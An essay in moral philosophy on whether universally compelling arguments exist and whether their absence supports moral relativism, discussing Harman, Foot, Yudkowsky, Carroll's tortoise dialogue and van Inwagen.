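# Universally compelling arguments and moral absolutism

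## What would it mean for morality to compel everyone?

Moral absolutism is the view that a single set of moral demands applies to everyone. Its main rival, moral relativism, holds that different people can be subject to different moral demands without any deeper demand on all of them that explains the difference. Relativist ideas go back at least to Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), they became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, when anthropologists such as Franz Boas and his students challenged the assumption that Western moral values were superior to all others.

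Part of the dispute is about persuasion. Some people may understand that an act is cruel, make no mistake of logic or fact, and still not care. It is natural to want an argument that would persuade even them. A universally compelling argument is one that every mind in a stated class would accept on understanding it. The class has to be stated because "all possible minds" includes far more than "all rational agents", meaning agents that reason validly, learn from evidence and take the means to their ends. (Whether rationality includes anything more, such as some concern for others, is disputed.) Many people suspect that if no such argument exists, morality binds only those who already care about it. Whether that follows depends on what "absolutism" and "binding everyone" mean, and each has several meanings.

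### Uses of "moral absolutism"

Some people use "absolutism" to mean that certain moral rules have no exceptions, such as that one must never lie, even to save a life. That is a view about the content of morality, and it is independent of the dispute with relativists. In the chapter *Relativism*, Shelly Kagan gives the example that killing is wrong except in self-defence. This principle has an exception but applies to everyone, so the kind of absolutist that relativists oppose can accept it. A relativist can likewise accept rules without exceptions. Kagan imagines one society whose code forbids all lies and another whose code permits white lies. If each code governs only its own members, as a relativist would hold, members of the stricter society live under an exceptionless rule even though no single code applies to everyone.

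Others mean that there is one moral truth for everybody, whatever exceptions it contains. Kagan describes this as a single code valid at all places and times, and points out that only differences in basic principles count against it. If one person made a promise and another did not, they have different obligations, but the same principle about promises covers both. Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of two drivers. Jack ought to keep left in England and Mary ought to keep right in France, but both may be following the same rule, which is to drive on the side that law and custom designate.

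Harman therefore defines relativism as the claim that a moral demand can apply to one person but not to another, even though the other is subject to some moral demands and no further moral demand on both of them explains the difference, given their situations. Because both people must be subject to some moral demands, infants do not count as evidence for relativism. Relativism in this sense could be true even if some demands applied to everyone. For example, a ban on torture might bind everyone while a ban on hurting animals bound only some people.

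Harman, himself a relativist, also gave "absolutism" a stronger meaning than one moral truth for all. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a later reply to two commentators, he defines it as the view that there is a single set of moral demands that applies to everyone "and which everyone has strong reasons to adhere to". He includes the second condition because, on his account of a moral framework, a set of demands determines what it is right or wrong for a person to do only if that person has strong reasons to comply. Proving that one moral code is true of all people would therefore not be enough to establish absolutism. Harman thought nobody could establish it. *Naturalism, absolutism, relativism* quotes him as saying it had always seemed obvious to him that "there are no basic moral demands that apply to everyone".

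Harman's opponents use "absolutism" in yet another sense. *A Critique of Harman's Empiric Relativism* (1993) defends absolutism, understood as the view that actions have a moral character independent of what individuals or groups think or feel about them. That is a claim about what moral facts depend on, and it leaves open whether everyone has strong reasons to heed them. A critic could therefore win the argument about independence without addressing the part of absolutism that Harman found hardest to believe.

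### What "morality binds everyone" can mean

Take the requirement not to torture anyone for amusement. Someone who says that it binds everyone might be making any of these claims, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. It is true of everyone: whoever tortures for amusement does wrong.
2. It applies to everyone whatever they want.
3. It gives everyone a reason to comply.
4. Ignoring it is irrational.
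5. Every rational agent would accept it after enough thought.
6. Accepting it would move every rational agent to act on it.
7. An argument exists that would bring every mind to accept it.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and examples from outside morality help to keep them apart.

A requirement can hold for everyone simply because everyone wants the same thing. Kant believed that all human beings necessarily want their own happiness, and he classed rules of prudence as hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do because of something they want. If he was right, "look after your health" holds for every human being but still depends on a want. A categorical requirement applies to an agent whatever the agent wants. Philippa Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, illustrates the difference with the example of a traveller. We tell him that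 he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home, and we withdraw the advice when we learn that he is going somewhere else. We do not withdraw "you should not torture him" when we learn that the torturer enjoys it.

Many requirements apply to people whatever they want, without giving them any reason to comply. Foot's examples are etiquette and club rules. Etiquette requires a third-person invitation to be answered in the third person, even if the guest thinks the custom silly. Similarly, a club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room would not say he was mistaken on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule still applies to the member, but he may have no reason to follow it. Such rules lack what Foot calls "automatic reason-giving force".

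They lack what is usually called authority, the power of a requirement to give those it applies to a real reason to comply. "Reason" here means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action, rather than whatever moves someone to act. If a reviewer attacks a book out of envy, the normative reason for attacking it is still the book's mistakes.

Philosophers often run applicability and authority together. Bloomfield (2013), setting out what error theorists object to in morality, lists its "categoricity", its "authority" and its "desire independence" as if they were names for one contentious feature. Brink (1992), in *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, shows what we gain by separating them. He sets out four claims, each plausible taken singly:

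- Moral requirements apply to agents independently of their aims or interests.
- Moral requirements give agents reasons for action.
- An agent's reasons depend on that agent's aims or interests.
- No aim or interest that an agent must have is necessarily connected with acting for the sake of others.

The first two claims together imply that a person with no concern for others still has a reason to help them, while the last two imply that such a person may have none. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which claim to give up. In 1972 Foot gave up the claim that moral requirements provide everyone with reasons, and concluded that morality is no different from etiquette in this respect. Her view changed more than once, and Alex Voorhoeve recounts that her last book made acting on moral reasons part of practical rationality. Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, ties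 moral obligations to the agent's desires instead, and argues that we can do so without losing morality's authority or our right to condemn immoral people. David Bakhurst, in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022), follows John McDowell in holding that moral reasons do not depend on desires.

Error theorists take the more drastic position that moral judgments are untrue because they presuppose a binding authority that nothing has. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, illustrates this with phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The chemists could all point to a flame and agree that phlogiston was escaping, even though phlogiston did not exist.

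Having a reason to do something also doesn't make it irrational not to do it, because other reasons may outweigh it. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, distinguishes three grades. Morality might always give some reason to comply; it might always give sufficient reason, so that acting morally is never a rational mistake; or it might be supreme, so that acting immorally is always a rational mistake. The weakest grade is compatible with moral reasons always being outweighed. Harman's "strong reasons" fall somewhere between the weakest grade and the strongest.

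Dorsey doubts that morality is supreme. In one of his cases, Sarah has promised a friend that she will greet the Queen of England with "Hey there, Queensie!" as a political gesture. As he describes the case, keeping the promise is the morally better choice, but he finds it very hard to believe that Sarah would act irrationally if she lost her nerve and followed protocol. The example is persuasive about small wrongs but has little bearing on torture, and Dorsey excludes the truly awful cases from his conclusion.

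"Irrational" is ambiguous. Foot uses it for people who defeat their own purposes. She says that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency, and that he need not be irrational either. Dorsey uses "rationally required" for whatever a person has decisive reason to do, which might go well beyond the person's purposes. In that wider sense, it could be irrational to ignore a requirement even if no amount of thought would lead the person to accept it. For example, a man who cares nothing about any pain more than a year away might skip a painless visit to the dentist today, knowing that this will cause him agony in eighteen months. Many of us would call that irrational, but he knows what is coming and his logic is sound, so it is unclear what further thinking would change his mind.

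Harman uses "accept a demand" to mean "intend to act in accordance with it", so in his sense anyone who accepts a moral demand is already disposed to act on it. In the more ordinary sense, to accept a requirement is to believe that it holds. An amoralist then seems possible, someone who understands moral claims, reasons well and agrees that an act is wrong, but is not moved. This is why the order of the list is only rough. An argument that convinced every mind that torture is wrong might leave some of them as willing to torture as before. Universal belief also wouldn't make the requirement true, since every mind could share a mistake.

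Going from rational agents to every mind widens the group that morality must compel, and it also adds the requirement that an argument compel them. Rational agents might all come to reject cruelty through experience, or by living among its victims, even if no argument would have persuaded them to.

### One requirement, three agents

Suppose an ordinary prison guard is tempted to torment a prisoner because he thinks it would be funny. All the claims about reasons and rationality look plausible in his case. He has some sympathy for people in pain, he would be ashamed if his children found out, and he already believes it would be wrong. If a friend reminds him of these things, he can feel the force of the argument. But his case doesn't help decide whether morality binds people regardless of what they want, because he wants much of what morality requires.

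The second agent is a collector who values nothing but stamps. He reasons validly, learns from evidence and takes the means to his ends. He would never torture anyone for his own amusement, because he doesn't value amusement, but some bored spectators offer him a rare stamp if he will torture the prisoner to amuse them. An absolutist will say that agreeing would be wrong, and that his indifference is no excuse. Relativists will disagree with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes appraiser relativism, on which we judge people by our own standards, from agent relativism, on which we judge them by theirs. An appraiser relativist can condemn the collector by our standards, but an agent relativist has to find one of the collector's own standards that he would violate, and there may be none.

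Whether the collector has a reason to refuse is harder to settle. On one view, the prisoner's pain counts against the act no matter who is considering it. On another, a consideration is a reason for him only if sound deliberation from his existing motives could lead him to act on it, and his motives are all about stamps. He is not irrational in Foot's sense, since taking the offer defeats none of his purposes. He would come to accept the requirement after enough thought only if reasoning can lead someone who cares just about stamps to care about other people's pain, and anyone who believes it can needs to explain the steps.

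The collector's case also shows why Harman's extra clause matters. Harman and Foot agreed that law or etiquette can apply to people who have no compelling reason to comply, but they disagreed about whether morality can too. On Foot's 1972 view, the collector can be a villain even if he has no reason to be anything else. Harman held that a moral demand applies to someone only if that person has a compelling reason to act on it, so if the collector really has none, the demand does not apply to him.

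The third agent is a system that rejects valid inferences. It accepts that torturing for amusement is wrong and that it is about to torture for amusement, but it does not conclude that what it is about to do is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), an essay written with artificial intelligence in mind, describes how one could build such a system. The essay starts with a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. A near copy of that mind contains a hidden mechanism, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little gray man under a trapdoor. The mechanism sets the output to −3 volts at that moment, so the copy does not accept the argument that the original accepts.

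The system threatens the claim that for every mind there is an argument that would persuade it. It does not threaten claims about what rational agents would accept, because it is not a rational agent. It may also fall outside morality, as infants arguably do, in which case the requirement would not apply to it. The collector is a harder case for an absolutist because his reasoning has no defect.

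He is a bigger problem for some versions of absolutism than for others. The view that there is one moral truth for everyone seems to need only that the requirement be true of him and apply to him whatever he wants. Harman's version also needs him to have a strong reason to follow it. Harman held that a person has a conclusive reason to act only if some sound reasoning would lead that person, given enough knowledge and intelligence, to decide to act. Requiring a reason is therefore very close to requiring that every rational agent could come to accept morality by thinking. The remaining questions are which of the seven claims absolutism needs and which of them are true.

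## Is there any argument that every possible mind must accept?

Yudkowsky thinks there is no argument, about morality or anything else, that every possible mind must accept, since he includes mad and sabotaged minds. He offers a count of possible minds, an argument about physical systems, and an explanation of why people expect such arguments to exist. His case depends mostly on the argument about physical systems.

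### Counting minds

The count comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), an essay Yudkowsky had published the day before. People kept asking him what artificial intelligences would be like, which he called a trick question because the label covers so much. Humans resemble one another because they share a brain architecture, but he thinks two artificial minds might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

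Yudkowsky then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A bit is either 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power of a trillion ways to fill in a trillion bits, a number about 301 billion digits long. He reasons that this gives a claim about all minds that many chances to be false, and a claim about at least one mind that many chances to be true. On this reasoning, the claim that all minds accept a particular argument looks very unlikely to be true.

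This reasoning is persuasive if each mind has some chance of rejecting an argument, independently of the others. Even if that chance were one in a trillion trillion, at least one mind would almost certainly reject the argument. But some generalisations follow from what the words mean, and then the number of cases is irrelevant. For example, a quarter of the whole numbers from 1 up to 2 to the power of a trillion are multiples of four, and none of those is odd. Someone who believes that accepting a certain argument is part of having a mind will say that the number of possible minds is irrelevant too.

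Yudkowsky writes only that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion, and the earlier essay claims that almost any logically consistent property belongs to some possible mind. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a mind could consistently understand an argument and reject it, which counting minds cannot establish. The count is more useful as a warning to people who make claims about all minds, because they have often just imagined what they themselves would do in a mind's place.

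Yudkowsky holds that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. This includes his own argument, but his view doesn't defeat itself, because he claims only that his conclusion is correct, not that every mind would accept it.

### Building a mind that disagrees

According to the physical argument, a mind is a physical system and accepting an argument is an event inside it. If one system responds to an argument in one way, we can describe another that obeys the same laws of physics and responds differently. The mind with the little gray man under its transistor is an example. Yudkowsky says that insisting a good enough argument would convince even that mind means imagining a little blue woman whom nobody built in, who appears from nowhere and strangles the gray man. He thinks that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind works.

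This argument is much stronger than the count because it shows how to make the exception. Exceptions are almost too easy to make. A program that answers "no" to everything will reject every argument, and no argument will stop a faulty calculator from displaying 5 for 2 + 2. A defender of universally compelling arguments can fairly reply that these devices understand nothing, and that a universally compelling argument only has to convince minds that understand it. The gray man's host is harder to dismiss because everything else in it works.

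But reversing one transistor may not change what the host believes. The transistor could read −3 volts while the mind still acts on the conclusion, infers other things from it and is surprised by evidence against it. Such a mind believes the conclusion but has a faulty indicator, like a car whose fuel gauge is stuck on empty. To produce a mind that really dissents, the gray man would have to interfere wherever the belief would have made a difference, which is a lot more work but physically possible.

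Being ready to draw the conclusion of a very short argument may be part of understanding its premises. If a man agrees that every bird in the cage is yellow and that Pip is a bird in the cage, but denies that Pip is yellow, we begin to wonder whether he knows what "every" means. Similarly, a system built to block that step might not understand the argument, in which case it would not be a counterexample. So there may be a few very short arguments that every mind accepts if it understands them.

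I do not think this gap in Yudkowsky's case helps the absolutist much.

Any argument that starts from uncontroversial premises and concludes that torture is wrong will be longer than the one about Pip. The longer an argument is, the easier it is to understand every line and still reject one of the steps.

The physical argument also doesn't settle whether the dissenter is mistaken. The calculator that displays 5 is wrong, and its existence would count against arithmetic only if a good proof had to match the output of every device anyone could build.

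### The reasonable core

Yudkowsky thinks people resist his conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness in every mind that can review the mind's workings and overrule them. A programmer's code would then be only a set of suggestions, and a sound argument would persuade the core regardless of the code. He answers that an artificial mind is its code, so there is no separate core to overrule it. A program can review its own code, but the programmer also wrote the part that does the reviewing.

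Yudkowsky connects the ghost with the hope of finding an ideal philosopher "of perfect emptiness", who assumes nothing and reaches the truth by argument alone. He says that removing every assumption and habit from a mind would leave a rock.

The diagnosis probably fits many people, but explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. Someone could reject the idea of a ghost in the machine and still think that anything worth calling a mind has certain habits of reasoning as part of how it works. That person would need to explain which habits these are and why they are enough to make the argument compelling. The rock example does show that a mind cannot get all of its reasoning from arguments, since it must be able to respond to arguments before any can affect it. Lewis Carroll made much the same point over a century earlier.

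### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the journal *Mind* published in 1895, starts from a small piece of Euclid. In slightly modernised form, it runs:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third thing, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

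Achilles says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then plays this reader and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the missing conditional, and it agrees. He writes down, as C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He thinks he has won, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, and that a reader might fail to see that it is true. Achilles asks it to grant this one too and writes down, as D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and still does not accept Z. When Achilles protests that logic would now force it to, the Tortoise has him write that down as well, as E. Months later they are still adding premises,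 and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says there are several million to come.

Achilles goes wrong by treating the step to the conclusion as one more premise, when it is something we do rather than something we believe. Once C is on the page, the Tortoise only has to apply *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P together with "if P, then Q". Writing down the rule as well would not help, because the Tortoise would need another inference to apply it to this case. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the lesson to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

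Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to Carroll's dialogue, that nobody replied to the dialogue in his lifetime, although it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. The dialogue shows that no argument can give the habit of inference to a mind that completely lacks it, because the mind would need the habit to follow the argument. Training or rewiring might instill it. But the dialogue does not cast doubt on whether Z follows from A and B, since that argument was already valid without the premises Achilles added.

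A mind that refused every inference would not survive long in the wild. It might know that it wanted to live and that the berries in front of it were deadly, and still eat them. We can therefore expect most surviving minds to agree on a good deal of simple logic, but there may still be no argument that every surviving mind accepts. A mind could reason well about food and danger while refusing a single argument about something else, and it might even benefit from the refusal. For example, people often fail to follow an argument when their income depends on not following it.

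### Two answers about one barrel

Learning from experience needs a starting point too. Under Bayes's rule, a mind updates its beliefs on new evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The rule does not specify the initial probabilities.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a barrel of red and white balls. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white, and each estimates the probability that the next ball is red. One follows Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of red balls so far plus one by the number of draws plus two, and gets (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7.

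Laplace's rule follows from Bayes's rule if the mind begins by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. If the proportion of red is p, the chance of drawing four reds and then a white is p⁴(1 − p). The mind weights each proportion by this chance and takes the average. This average is the integral of p⁵(1 − p) from 0 to 1, which is 1/42, divided by the integral of p⁴(1 − p) over the same range, which is 1/30, giving 5/7.

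The other mind says 2/7. It could reach this answer by being certain from the start that each draw has a 2/7 chance of being red, whatever came before. This mind has only one hypothesis, with a probability of 1. Bayes's rule multiplies that probability by a small number and then rescales it to 1, so nothing changes. After 400 red balls and 100 white, both minds have followed Bayes's rule correctly, but the first puts the chance of red at about 0.80 and the second still puts it at 2/7.

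We can't tell from the figure alone which mind is being reasonable. If you had packed the barrel yourself with six red balls and six white, and nobody was putting the balls back, two of the seven balls left after these five draws would be red, and you would be right to say that the chance of drawing red next is 2/7.

Certainty sets the stubborn mind apart. A third mind might be almost as stubborn but allow one chance in a million that Laplace's starting assumption is right. After forty red balls and ten white, Bayes's rule gives it odds of about 320,000 to 1 in favour of that assumption, and it now gives red a probability of about 0.79. Evidence can bring minds with very different starting assumptions closer to agreement, provided they allow some chance that they are wrong.

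So obeying Bayes's rule is not enough to make something a rational agent, if a rational agent has to learn from evidence. The stubborn mind will never learn anything about the proportion of red balls. Stranger minds could consider an event less likely the more often it has happened. If you told one of them that its method had always failed, it would take this as evidence that the method was about to work.

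Yudkowsky says that many philosophers call Bayesian reasoning arbitrary because a suitably chosen prior can lead to any conclusion. He thinks they are again asking for the philosopher of perfect emptiness, a mind that starts with no assumptions. His reply seems fair, because we can think some starting points are better than others without having an argument that would persuade a mind to give up the worst of them.

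### Mathematics and science

If no argument persuades every possible mind, then arithmetic and geology lack universally compelling arguments just as ethics does. Yudkowsky accepts this, and holds that validity and objectivity, among other things, cannot depend on persuading everyone. Someone could build a mind that believed the earth was 6,000 years old and kept believing it whatever fossils or rock samples it was shown. Nobody thinks this makes the age of the earth a matter of opinion. The lack of a universally compelling argument therefore cannot be enough by itself to rule out facts about whether torture is wrong.

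People sometimes use the essay to argue against moral facts, and forum posts were still citing it in May 2026. For example, *a philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets*, from August 2025, sets out a philosophy that leaves out every belief it can, including belief in moral facts. Part of its case against moral facts is that possible minds could find different things compelling, and that even their most common tendencies have exceptions. The post adds that if rational minds did tend to follow one principle, it would be more precise to say that they follow that principle than that they act morally.

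A commenter replied that there might be minds that think 2 + 2 = 5, "but they are wrong", and that anyone making a point about truth has to specify that they mean rational minds. The commenter also thought that threats and rewards already deal with people who feel no internal compulsion.

The commenter is right that the variety of minds does not count against moral truth. But the post also raises the question of where moral facts would be, and notes that no definition of them in terms of physics or mathematics has convinced people generally. The post does not single out morality, because it assumes nearly as little about mathematics. It treats theorems as what formal systems allow us to derive, and holds that we need not suppose there is a fact about whether the continuum hypothesis is true. (The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither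 prove nor refute.) Another commenter objected that most working mathematicians do believe in mathematical facts, probably for good reasons. The post's author calls the post an exercise and does not endorse all of it.

Restricting the question to rational minds also changes the comparison with mathematics. People who say that mathematics has universally compelling arguments mean that anyone sane and clever enough would accept, for example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. They don't count calculators or lunatics as exceptions. In this sense mathematics probably does have universally compelling arguments, but it is much less clear that ethics has any.

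### Who counts as sane?

An absolutist might reply that every sane mind would accept a certain argument against torture. This claim is substantive only if sanity doesn't include accepting the argument, and then somebody has to show that sane minds would accept it. If the absolutist instead says that a mind which understands the argument and rejects it cannot be sane, the claim is true by definition. We could prove in the same way that all sane minds love liquorice. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* mentions people who do the same with the word "mind".

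In arithmetic, we can take on that burden by defining a sane mind as one that tends to form true beliefs about many subjects from many kinds of evidence. This definition doesn't mention sums, but we can show that a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will do badly by it. Whenever it puts two apples with two others, it will expect to find five and be surprised. This argument is somewhat circular, because we use our own arithmetic to decide that the mind has miscounted. But any mind that checks its methods has to use some of those methods to do so.

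The stamp collector from the earlier example passes this test. His indifference to the prisoner does not lead him to predict anything wrongly. He expects the screams, and he knows exactly what the stamp is worth. Unlike rejecting arithmetic, not caring about pain does not reduce the number of stamps he ends up with.

An absolutist could define sanity to include some concern for other people's pain. There might be a good case for this, since many of us already call a man irrational if he ignores his own agony eighteen months from now, however good his logic is. But the absolutist has to make that case. Otherwise, the definition only excludes the collector from the discussion and gives him no reason to refuse the stamp.

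### What should a good argument achieve?

Robert Nozick made fun of the wish for irresistible arguments in his book *Philosophical Explanations*. Schmidtz (2002), in *Robert Nozick*, quotes him as saying that a philosophical argument tries to get someone to believe something whether or not he wants to believe it. But the penalty for refusing is "rather weak", because anyone who doesn't mind the label "irrational" can happily keep his old belief. Nozick suggests that perhaps philosophers need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain that kill anyone who refuses the conclusion.

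Even this argument would not persuade everyone, because it would kill those who rejected it without changing their minds. An absolutist who declares every dissenter insane also excludes dissenters without persuading them. Nozick himself wanted philosophy to guide readers without forcing them, and he thought a book written this way would not even try to convince everybody.

Peter van Inwagen deals with the question more formally in *The Problem of Evil*. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, describe three standards he considers for a successful argument. The strictest requires a knockdown argument from indisputable premises, and another requires that the argument convert an opponent in an ideal debate. Van Inwagen thinks both of these are too strict. He doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could win over a determined opponent,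 "however rational".

Van Inwagen prefers to imagine a debate before an audience of ideal agnostics, people with no initial leaning either way. In the Gifford Archives summary of his lectures, an ideal proponent presents the argument and an ideal critic points out its weaknesses. The argument fails if the proponent cannot persuade the audience to accept its conclusion, even with as much time as needed. He believes that every argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails even this test.

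Fischer and Tognazzini find this puzzling, because if the other standards are too high on the grounds that no philosophical argument meets them, it is hard to see why van Inwagen's own is not too high as well. They suggest that an argument might succeed by making a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. Alexander adds that, on van Inwagen's view, anyone who is agnostic about a philosophical thesis should stay agnostic forever, and nobody could ideally hold such a thesis because of a philosophical argument. Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly argue that the idea of an ideal agnostic is incoherent when applied to a paradigm of a successful argument. Hu defends van Inwagen against them in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*.

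Fischer and Tognazzini's standard seems more useful because it lets us say that some philosophical arguments are better than others. But even if van Inwagen is right, his view does not favour relativists over absolutists. Relativism is a substantive philosophical thesis, so the arguments for it would fail his test too. An absolutist who cannot convert a determined opponent is therefore no worse off than anyone else who holds a philosophical view.

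### Rational agents only

Van Inwagen's determined opponents are rational, and so is the stamp collector, which makes them more troubling for an absolutist than a mind with a gray man inside it. (Yudkowsky himself did not conclude that morality is arbitrary, and a month later he published his own account of what "right" means.)

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, think a collector could understand every argument against torture and still torture the prisoner for the stamp. Others think that reasoning long and clearly enough would change what he cares about. The question for absolutism is therefore whether every rational agent would come to accept that torturing the prisoner is wrong, and refuse to do it.

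## Why does the lack of such arguments seem to lead to relativism?

If no argument would convince every rational agent to reject torture, some people might not reject it even though they make no mistake of fact or logic. Harman bases a short argument for relativism on this possibility. He assumes that a moral demand does not apply to people who refuse it without making such a mistake, and that such people exist.

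### The derivation

Under Harman's Assumption 1, a moral demand applies to a person only if the person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the relevant facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality, stupidity, confusion or mental illness. Accepting a demand means intending to act on it. The ignorance and the defects must be nonmoral. Otherwise an absolutist could call indifference to other people a defect, and anyone who rejected a demand to help others would then have a defect.

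Call someone who refuses a demand without any of these faults a clear-headed refuser. According to Assumption 2S, every moral demand has a clear-headed refuser who is subject to some moral demands. The derivation then runs:

1. Pick any moral demand, for example that one must not torture people for amusement.
2. By Assumption 2S, this demand has a clear-headed refuser who is subject to some moral demands. Call her Bea.
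3. By Assumption 1, the demand applies to Bea only if she accepts it, or if one of the listed faults explains why she doesn't.
4. She doesn't accept it, and no such fault explains why, so the demand does not apply to her.
5. The same reasoning works for every other demand, though the refuser may be a different person each time.
6. Therefore no moral demand applies to everyone who is subject to some moral demands.

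This argument is valid as long as "accept" means the same thing throughout. In Assumption 2S, Harman writes of accepting something "as a legitimate demand", which sounds more like a belief than an intention. Someone might think a demand legitimate without intending to obey it, or obey it out of habit while thinking it nonsense. Harman says intention is what matters, so Bea has to be someone who does not intend to comply, whatever she believes.

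If Assumption 2S is true, there is no universally compelling argument for any moral demand. Suppose, for example, that some argument would lead every rational agent who understood it to accept the ban on torture. Anyone who refused the ban would then have failed to think something through, which is one of the faults on Harman's list. Nobody thinking clearly would refuse the ban, so Assumption 2S would be false.

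But the lack of such arguments does not establish Assumption 2S. It shows at most that someone could clear-headedly refuse the ban, while Harman needs someone who actually does. Perhaps everybody already accepts the ban because of sympathy or upbringing, without needing an argument.

The refuser must also be subject to some moral demands, which rules out the stamp collector. He has no defect and accepts no moral demands, so under Assumption 1 none apply to him. He is outside morality altogether, as infants arguably are, so his case can't show that people within morality are subject to different demands. (He is still a problem for Harman's stronger version of absolutism if "everyone" includes him.) Yudkowsky's mind with the little gray man inside it doesn't help Harman's argument either, because a defect explains its refusal and Assumption 1 therefore doesn't exempt it. Harman needs people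 who take part of morality seriously and clear-headedly reject another part.

### Must people be able to accept the demands that apply to them?

Harman had already connected moral demands with motives in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). His main example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up honouring the members of the "family" and despising everyone else, and whose job today is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we tried to persuade him not to, he would only be amused. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, or that it would be wrong of him, because this would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal, call the murder a terrible thing and send the police after him.

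Harman calls judgments such as "it was wrong of him to do that" inner judgments, and his relativism in 1975 covers only these. He neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. He thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, although we can say that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong. Harman thinks this is because moral considerations could not have moved Hitler. He doesn't think the size of the crime explains it, because Stalin also killed millions, and "it was wrong of him" sounds less odd if we imagine, as an admirer might, that Stalin acted in anguish to prevent something even worse. Moral considerations could have moved Stalin if he had been like that.

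Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it is odd to tell the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but thinks it is merely pointless, not senseless. It would be senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have run over a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to reasons. But the killer understands moral claims and rejects them. If someone told him "you ought to kill Ortcutt", he would understand and agree, so the denial of that sentence should make sense too. Lomasky also imagines telling a third person that the killer ought not to do it. This person hates murder but believes that people must keep their promises, and knows that the killer agreed to a contract. Here the remark makes sense and might change the listener's mind.

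Lomasky seems right about how people talk. Most people who read about a contract killing would readily say that the killer ought not to have done it. Harman himself later gave up the idea that relativism is best understood as a claim about the logical form of moral judgments, as he explains in *Moral relativism is moral realism*.

Assumption 1 has a better defence, which does not depend on what sounds odd. Harman holds that moral demands apply only to people who have a compelling reason to comply, and that people have such a reason only if sound, well-informed reasoning would lead them to comply. Together, these views imply that a moral demand applies only to people who would accept it if they were free of ignorance and defects. To support the first view, Harman contrasts moral demands with laws. A law may require something of you even when nobody enforces it and you have no moral reason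 to obey it. We would say that you have a legal obligation, but it would be strange to say that you legally *ought* to obey. If morality requires something of you, however, then you ought to do it.

The claim that reasons depend on the person's own reasoning is more controversial. William Frankena thought arguments of this kind confuse reasons that justify with reasons that motivate, but Bernard Williams later defended a similar claim at length. In 1975 Harman assumed that rationality cannot supply moral motives by itself and that Kant was wrong to think it could. Anyone who accepts Kant's view of reason will therefore think Harman assumed much of what he needed to prove.

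### The Hopi and the hired killer

Assumption 2S is very ambitious, since it requires that every moral demand have someone who clear-headedly refuses it. Harman mainly relies on a weaker version, Assumption 2W, which needs only one pair of people, say Ann and Ben. A moral demand applies to Ann, but Ben clear-headedly refuses it, though he is subject to some other moral demands. Neither accepts any deeper demand that, given their situations, would explain the difference, and neither would accept one if they were better informed or reasoned better.

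Under Assumption 1, Ann's demand does not apply to Ben, and no deeper demand that applies to them both explains the difference. This is relativism as Harman defines it, though some other demands might still apply to everyone.

Harman's first example comes from Richard Brandt's book *Hopi Ethics* (1954), a study of the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people. Harman thinks that typical middle-class Americans are subject to a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals. On Brandt's evidence, he says, a typical Hopi does not accept such a strong demand, and this does not seem to be due to ignorance or irrationality. Neither group seems to accept a deeper principle that would explain why the demand applies only to the Americans.

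It is unclear whether the example shows all this. Harman says in a note that the Hopi recognise a weaker principle of concern for animals, so the two groups may agree on the basic principle and disagree about how much suffering is "needless". He also notes that Brandt came to believe that human psychology makes us care about animals' pain, except when we mistakenly think they feel hardly any. If Brandt was right, anyone who fully appreciated the animals' pain would feel some concern for them. That concern might not make everyone accept the American demand, but Harman would need to show that the remaining difference did not depend on any mistake.

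His second example is professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. He is "inclined to suppose" that some of them are well informed, have reasoned correctly and are not mentally ill. But for the example to work, the killer must also be subject to some moral demands, or he would be outside morality like the stamp collector. The employee of Murder, Incorporated meets this condition better because he honours his fellow gangsters.

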